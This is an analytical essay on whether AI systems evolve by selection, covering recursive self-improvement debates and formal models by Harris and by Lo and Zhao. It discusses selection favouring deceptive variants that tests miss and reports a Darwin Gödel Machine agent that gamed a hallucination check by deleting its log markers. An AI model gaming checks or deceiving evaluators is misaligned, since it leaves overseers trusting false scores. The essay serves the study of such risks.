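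*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims the opposite, that selection acts on whatever designers do not control. This needs some qualification, because an uncontrolled feature matters to selection only if it varies, affects how much a system is copied, and passes to the copies. For example, designers don't control which day of the week a user first opens a program, but that has no effect on the program's descendants.

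Control is also a matter of degree, and can be measured with the earlier formula for fading inheritance. Suppose selection increases an unwanted tendency by an amount S in each generation, and a fraction r of the accumulated tendency reaches the next generation. The inherited amount cannot exceed S × r / (1 − r). If developers remove 90 percent of the tendency before every release, r is 0.1 and the limit is about a ninth of S. If they copy the weights faithfully and can't detect the tendency, r is one and the formula sets no limit.

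Developers can sometimes remove a tendency they haven't noticed. If it exists only in a model's weights, training the next model from scratch will eliminate it. But if they train the new model on the old one's output, the tendency may partly survive. Selection on uncontrolled features is therefore strongest where people keep building on the same weights, memories or code.

Deleting the deceptive variants that tests catch leaves the ones that tests miss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 variants deceive their users, and tests catch 90 of them. If developers delete those 90, the deceptive share falls from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, which supports Boudry's claim that developers select against deception. The developers have mostly solved the problem unless the remaining ten then leave more copies than the honest variants. In that case deception can become common again, and repeating the same tests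 won't help.

Preventing competition would also stop selection. Hendrycks describes an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI. He grants that global coordination could prevent natural selection, but considers this unlikely. Even a monopoly would have to control how users modified their copies, or variation and selection could return among those copies.

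No single answer covers all AI systems, because they differ in who controls copying, what the copies inherit and how many generations are likely:

| Population | Who decides what gets copied | What copies inherit | Pace of generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's successive models | The company, with pressure from customers and regulators | Methods and data, sometimes weights | Usually months |
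| Public variants of a model with published weights | Many independent users | Weights, plus the users' changes | Days or weeks are possible |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests that researchers wrote | The parent's code, with revisions | As fast as the system can write and test them |
| Unsupervised agents that copy themselves | No one | Whatever they copy, such as weights, code and memory | Limited mainly by the computers they can reach |

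Hendrycks's conclusion is most plausible for the last row and least plausible for the first. The second row is the hardest to judge because inheritance is faithful and no one controls the whole population, but users still choose most of the changes and which variants to keep.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators check directly for an evolutionary loop. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in them, what produces those changes, what favors some variants over others, and what the system can reach on the internet or in the physical world. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Such records could show whether selection or something else explains a feature. If an unrequested feature appears in one model and disappears after retraining, natural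 selection isn't needed to explain it. If the feature becomes steadily more common over many generations, and the variants that have it leave more copies because of it, selection is probably at work even though no one chose the feature.

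## AI systems that design their successors: what evolutionary reasoning can predict

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion." If he was right, people will stop being the main source of designed variation, and the speed of change will depend on how well each generation of machines designs the next.

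### Is the pace of evolution any guide?

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky contrasted natural selection, which tries everything out in reality, with intelligence, which can reason by simulation. He considered the two almost completely different in several important ways. His dialogue *Surprised by Brains* compares their speed through a Believer and a Skeptic who argue about what the first humans might achieve. Natural selection has needed hundreds of thousands of years for each new complex adaptation, and the Believer expects brains to begin an era of intelligent design. The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50 percent faster, in which case they would need another eight billion years to catch up, and the Sun would swell up first. The Skeptic's mistake is to judge brains by the pace of natural selection.

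Tyler denied that self-improving AI would begin a new kind of process. He thought intelligence had influenced its own evolution for hundreds of millions of years, through mate choice and learned behavior. But an animal's discoveries could affect its descendants' genes only through the Baldwin effect, which is slow. Tyler thought the largest change came when people acquired culture, a form of inheritance that they can add their discoveries to directly. Engineers have designed computers for decades, and machines already help to design other machines. He therefore expected the near future to bring mostly the consequences of changes that began long ago.

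The two positions are closer on speed than they look, because culture changes much faster than genes do, and Tyler expected it to produce superintelligence soon. They disagree about whether to extrapolate from the history of technology. That history is a reasonable guide to what comes next if culture was the big change, but it could be as misleading as the Skeptic's eight billion years if machines that redesign their own thinking are as different from human engineers as engineers are from natural selection. Neither position includes a rate of improvement.

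The economist Robin Hanson debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. The team pioneered the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but the tools did not make even the team itself radically productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a team can use its output in its next round of work. An AI system might improve its own ability to design, whereas Engelbart's tools did not make his engineers more intelligent.

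### What hominid evolution can show

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence about whether each further gain in intelligence gets harder to achieve. That is a separate question from how fast design proceeds, so he can use this evidence even if the pace of natural selection is no guide to the pace of design.

He introduces this question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,156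 rounds in both cases (1.0006¹¹⁵⁶ ≈ 2), so the difference is due entirely to how long each round lasts. Someone who had only a graph of the slow reactor could not have predicted the faster growth from it.

For self-improving AI, k is the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An effort of 1,000 units would yield 6.908 units of improvement, reinvesting those units would raise the yield to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, AI would speed up economic growth gradually. If k is far above one and each round of improvement is short, a single system could pull far ahead of everyone else.

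Fossils offer evidence on whether each improvement in intelligence is much harder to achieve than the last. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky admits that choosing other fossils would give other intervals, so he also points to brain size, which grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If each improvement had required far more selection than the previous one, growth should have slowed and other species should have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far more poisonous than all the others, but only humans have language with complex grammar.

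A critic could answer that selection on brains became much more intense as hominids came to compete by thinking, so a constant rate of improvement might hide steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified but doubts that this explains so much, because there is a limit to how much stronger selection can speed up a sequence of mutations that depend on one another. A few hundred thousand generations separate us from chimpanzees. At his earlier estimate of a thousand generations per step, that leaves time for a few hundred successive steps, which fits the observation that human brains look mostly like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

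This is reasonable evidence against a general law that intelligence runs into steeply diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about engineering because changes that were easy for natural selection could be hard for a designer, and vice versa. Yudkowsky treats the link between the two kinds of difficulty as a separate problem. A selection effect also weakens the evidence. Only a lineage whose brains kept improving could study its own fossils, so we would find a record like ours even if most lineages had stalled.

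### Programs that rewrite programs

Several recent AI systems run a loop of variation and selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention three that differ in what gets copied:

| System | What gets copied | Who proposes variants | What selects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs that solve a set problem | An AI system that modifies earlier programs | Evaluations of the programs |
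| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code of coding agents | Agents that modify their own code | Coding tests that researchers wrote |
| AIDE² (2026) | The code of an AI research agent | The agent itself | Evaluations of the modified agent |

AlphaEvolve improves solutions, but the program it keeps need not make it any better at writing the next one, just as a better pigeon doesn't make its owner a better breeder. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² keep code that also helps to write later variants, so their results feed back into the process. This is closer to recursive self-improvement, though changing an agent's code can leave its underlying language model unchanged.

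All three systems can copy code exactly, so inheritance is no obstacle to cumulative selection. How much selection contributes is less obvious. Suppose a program scores 50 on a test, an AI system writes ten variants, and the best one scores 54. If the variants average 49, rewriting lowered the score by 1 on average and choosing the best added 5. If they average 53, rewriting added 3 and choosing added only 1. The best score rises by 4 in both cases, but the transmission term in the Price equation is −1 in the first and +3 in the second. Progress depends mainly on how many variants can be tested in the first case, and in the second on how well the system can design, which may itself be improving.

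When AI systems design their successors, selection still keeps whatever scores well, as it does in older evolutionary algorithms. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a check for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports running a tool that it never ran, by removing the log markers that the check relied on. Designing the variations doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because a system that can read the code around a test can find a way past it in one step.

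Lo and Zhao also see a resemblance to evolution in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents working in parallel took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations, and another 17 hours to write and verify it in a form that a computer can check. The agents generated many approaches and built on the promising ones, but they also shared findings along the way, so one idea could descend from several others. They produced a proof rather than a better agent. AI systems have also helped develop the theory of their own evolution. Harris used ChatGPT to help with his proofs, and Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to extend their model and derive several results. In both cases, people chose the questions and checked the answers.

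### Evolution on a tree of designs

Harris asks how the mathematics of natural selection changes when variants are designed. He begins with a standard model in which mutations are small and can reverse each other, and even there the fittest type need not win. Suppose organisms vary in two traits, and one peak in the fitness landscape is twice as high as another but only a tenth as wide. If a typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak is wide, most offspring of organisms at the top of that peak are much less fit than their parents. By Harris's formula, the lineage on the narrow peak multiplies by 0.76 each generation and the one on the broad peak by 0.90, so the lineage on the broad peak takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest," and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

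A population of this kind eventually settles into a stable mixture, because mutations keep leading back to earlier types. Harris doesn't expect AI systems to settle this way, because a system may design a successor that has little in common with it, and possible designs are practically endless. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

He therefore places programs on a branching tree that never leads back to an earlier design. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. People do not control these designs, but they do set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allot to its descendants. To find the next generation, he multiplies each program's share of the population by its fitness, divides the result among the successors it designs, and rescales the shares so they add up to one.

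In this model, fitness can fall forever. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, there is nothing to select between, so the selection term is zero in every generation. The transmission term reduces fitness toward zero, so Fisher's theorem doesn't apply. Harris notes that a temporarily less fit design could be a necessary step toward a much better one, so even a capable designer might build worse successors.

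Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth factor of a program's descendants over many generations. A program's ability to design good designers therefore matters more in the long run than its own performance. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. Starting from equal numbers, A's lineage leads by 3 to 2 after one generation, but trails by 3 to 4 after two and by 3 to 1,024 after ten.

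### Locked copies and the reward for deception

Harris then adds a condition, η-locking, under which fitness does rise. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

A small example illustrates its effect. A program has fitness 2, and the new designs it produces have fitness 1, as do all their descendants. Without locking, average fitness drops from 2 to 1 and stays there. Now let 10 percent of the first program's offspring be locked copies:

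| Generation | Locked copies of the first program | Everything else | Share of those locked copies | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 1.8 | 98% | 1.98 |

The locked copies double every generation while the others only replace themselves. Even if η were one in a thousand, the locked copies would reach half the population by generation 11.

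Harris proves that average fitness approaches the maximum reachable value whenever η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit. This result requires the copies to stay locked. If a program merely has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, he guarantees only that the long-run average growth factor will not end up below η times the maximum. Without an upper limit on fitness, ever fitter new designs can keep displacing the locked copies, and a large fraction of their offspring can be useless in every generation.

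In this theorem, selection finds the best reachable design, meaning the best one that some chain of designers would actually produce. That may be far from the best design possible. The theorem also treats a program's fitness as fixed, so a locked copy remains as valuable in its thousandth generation as in its first. In practice, people might stop giving resources to an old program because their needs had changed. Harris lists other simplifications, such as leaving out communication between systems and the merging of codebases, both of which are common in software.

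Developers could largely satisfy the locking condition by archiving old versions and continuing to run the good ones. But the theorem concerns fitness, and maximum fitness is good for people only if developers reward the right things. Suppose an evaluator can't fully distinguish real capability from apparent capability, so a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from capability and what it gains from deceiving the evaluator. Harris assumes that a program can have any combination of the two and that successors inherit them independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the maximum fitness is 13, and a population can approach it only by approaching both limits. Evolution in the model therefore favors programs that combine the greatest capability with the deception that adds most to fitness.

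The result relies heavily on independence. If deceiving people took resources away from useful work, the systems with the highest total fitness might deceive very little. If evaluators usually caught deceptive systems and cut their resources, honesty would have the highest fitness on that dimension, and the same theorem would favor honest systems. The proof therefore doesn't show that deception is inevitable, but it does show that if capability and deception are independent, rewarding capability more strongly won't drive out deception that is also rewarded.

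Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. He grants that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, but there would be no specific reward for deceiving human evaluators. The agent that removed the log markers shows how limited this protection is, because an automatic check rewarded it for hiding evidence, and the score would still have misled people who relied on it.

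### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts through selection alone with how fast it adapts when its members can also learn and search. In their model, every individual chooses between two actions. In each generation, the same action succeeds for everyone, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds.

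Let p be the probability that the first action succeeds and f the fraction of a lineage that chooses it. The lineage's loss of growth per generation, compared with the best possible lineage, is:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p was 0.4 for a long time and suddenly becomes 0.6. Individuals who still behave as if it were 0.4 lose 0.081 per generation. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behavior. Lo and Zhao simulated three ways for the population to recover:

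| Mechanism | What changes in each generation | Generations until 99% of the loss is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Well-adapted individuals leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also learn, close 10% of their remaining gap, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also generate a variant that closes up to half of the gap before they learn | 6.2 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. If it started ten times rarer, selection would take about 28 more generations (log 10 / 0.081). With learning, its rarity hardly matters, because the other lineages can improve without being replaced by its descendants.

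This ranking holds only if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−0.081) of the gap per generation, or about 7.8 percent in this example. If learning closes only 1 percent, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, which is longer than with selection alone, even though it has both selection and learning. This happens because slow learners improve enough to weaken selection against them but not enough to match the well-adapted lineage, so they persist for longer.

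The model's assumptions also favor the faster mechanisms. Darwinian evolution in the model has no mutation, so it can only spread behavior that already exists. Agents that search always move in the right direction, with only the size of each step uncertain, whereas real designers often make things worse. The figures therefore illustrate how the mechanisms differ, but don't estimate how much faster AI systems will improve than organisms.

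Tyler and Yudkowsky's dispute fits this scheme fairly well. Tyler's writable inheritance corresponds to the Lamarckian mechanism, and Yudkowsky's foresight is closer to search. In the example, inherited learning multiplies the speed of adaptation by 6.6, and search multiplies it by a further 3.5. This ordering matches Tyler's claim about which change was larger, but it depends on the parameters. If learning closed 8 percent of the gap and agents generated many variants that could each close nearly all of it, search would contribute more.

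### More variants and the wrong target

Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation in the model, but with diminishing returns. If each variant can close at most half the gap, removing 99 percent of the loss takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. However many variants there are, they can at most halve the gap before learning begins. If a variant can close the entire gap, the benefit has no ceiling, but it grows only as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n variants. Going from a hundred variants to ten thousand raises this sum only from 5.2 to 9.8.

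An agent that uses resources to try each variant should therefore stop at some point. Lo and Zhao find that if each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the agent uses the least in total by trying nine variants when one variant could close the whole gap, five when it could close half, and three when it could close a fifth. When a variant can close only half a percent, the best choice is not to search at all. So an agent trying to save resources searches less on harder problems, where people might most want it to search more.

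These calculations treat variants as independent attempts. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged findings, so one agent's partial success could improve the others' next attempts. The formula omits that benefit, so it may understate what a large group can achieve.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best behavior is still 0.6, but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 0.55. The agents approach 0.55 as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, and extra variants only get them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but their actual loss falls from 0.081 to 0.005 and then stops falling.

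That is still a large improvement, so a slightly wrong target can be much better than no adaptation. But if the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 0.2, a badly wrong target, their loss rises from 0.081 to 0.38 while their scores improve as steadily as before.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects both errors, because a few individuals had the right behavior from the start and reproduction depends on actual outcomes. Larger errors are corrected faster because they reduce reproduction more in each generation. By the formula for R, the well-adapted lineage needs fewer than 30 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population when the target is 0.2, but nearly 1,800 when it is 0.55.

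AI developers can't count on this correction, because it requires that some systems already behave correctly and that resources go to systems according to their real results. If developers use the same faulty evaluation to decide which systems to copy, selection will favor the wrong target too. This is the situation in Harris's model, where evaluators' decisions are the fitness function. Lo and Zhao therefore recommend evaluating actual outcomes independently and being able to reject changes or slow the process down.

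Neither model is enough to answer Good's question. Lo and Zhao hold the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant and the number of variants constant, so their agents never get better at improving themselves. Harris allows later programs to be better designers, but he doesn't say how likely this is. To predict whether self-improvement will explode or fizzle out, we would need to know how design ability changes from one generation to the next, and selection theory assumes this rather than deriving it.

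### Two readings of the same mathematics

Both papers use the word "evolution" for processes that don't meet some of the assumptions biologists usually make. A defender of the broad view can point out that this produced useful results. Harris started with the Price equation and Fisher's theorem, identified the step that fails when mutation is large and directed, and found a condition that restores rising fitness. Lo and Zhao added learning and then search to a model of natural selection, which let them measure all three on one scale. Someone who believed that designed systems do not evolve might never have tried either approach.

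A defender of the narrow view can reply that none of the new results came from biology. The theorem about maximum fitness comes from locked copies, which organisms don't produce. The speed of agent-directed adaptation comes from assumptions about learning and search. Someone who knew only that AI systems evolve, and reasoned from what usually happens in biology, would have expected gradual change and had no reason to look for η-locking. Lo and Zhao's own comparison of their model with biology supports this reply. They match Darwinian evolution with natural selection and their variants with offspring, but the nearest biological counterpart they list for agent-directed evolution is reproductive investment, which they label an analogy.

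The two readings are compatible because one concerns methods and the other concerns conclusions. Harris used population genetics to track which lineages grow, and this method works for any fitness values and any rule for producing successors. To predict whether fitness would rise, he also had to specify how the programs design their successors. Yudkowsky's narrow definition would have required him to do that before calling the process "evolution" at all.
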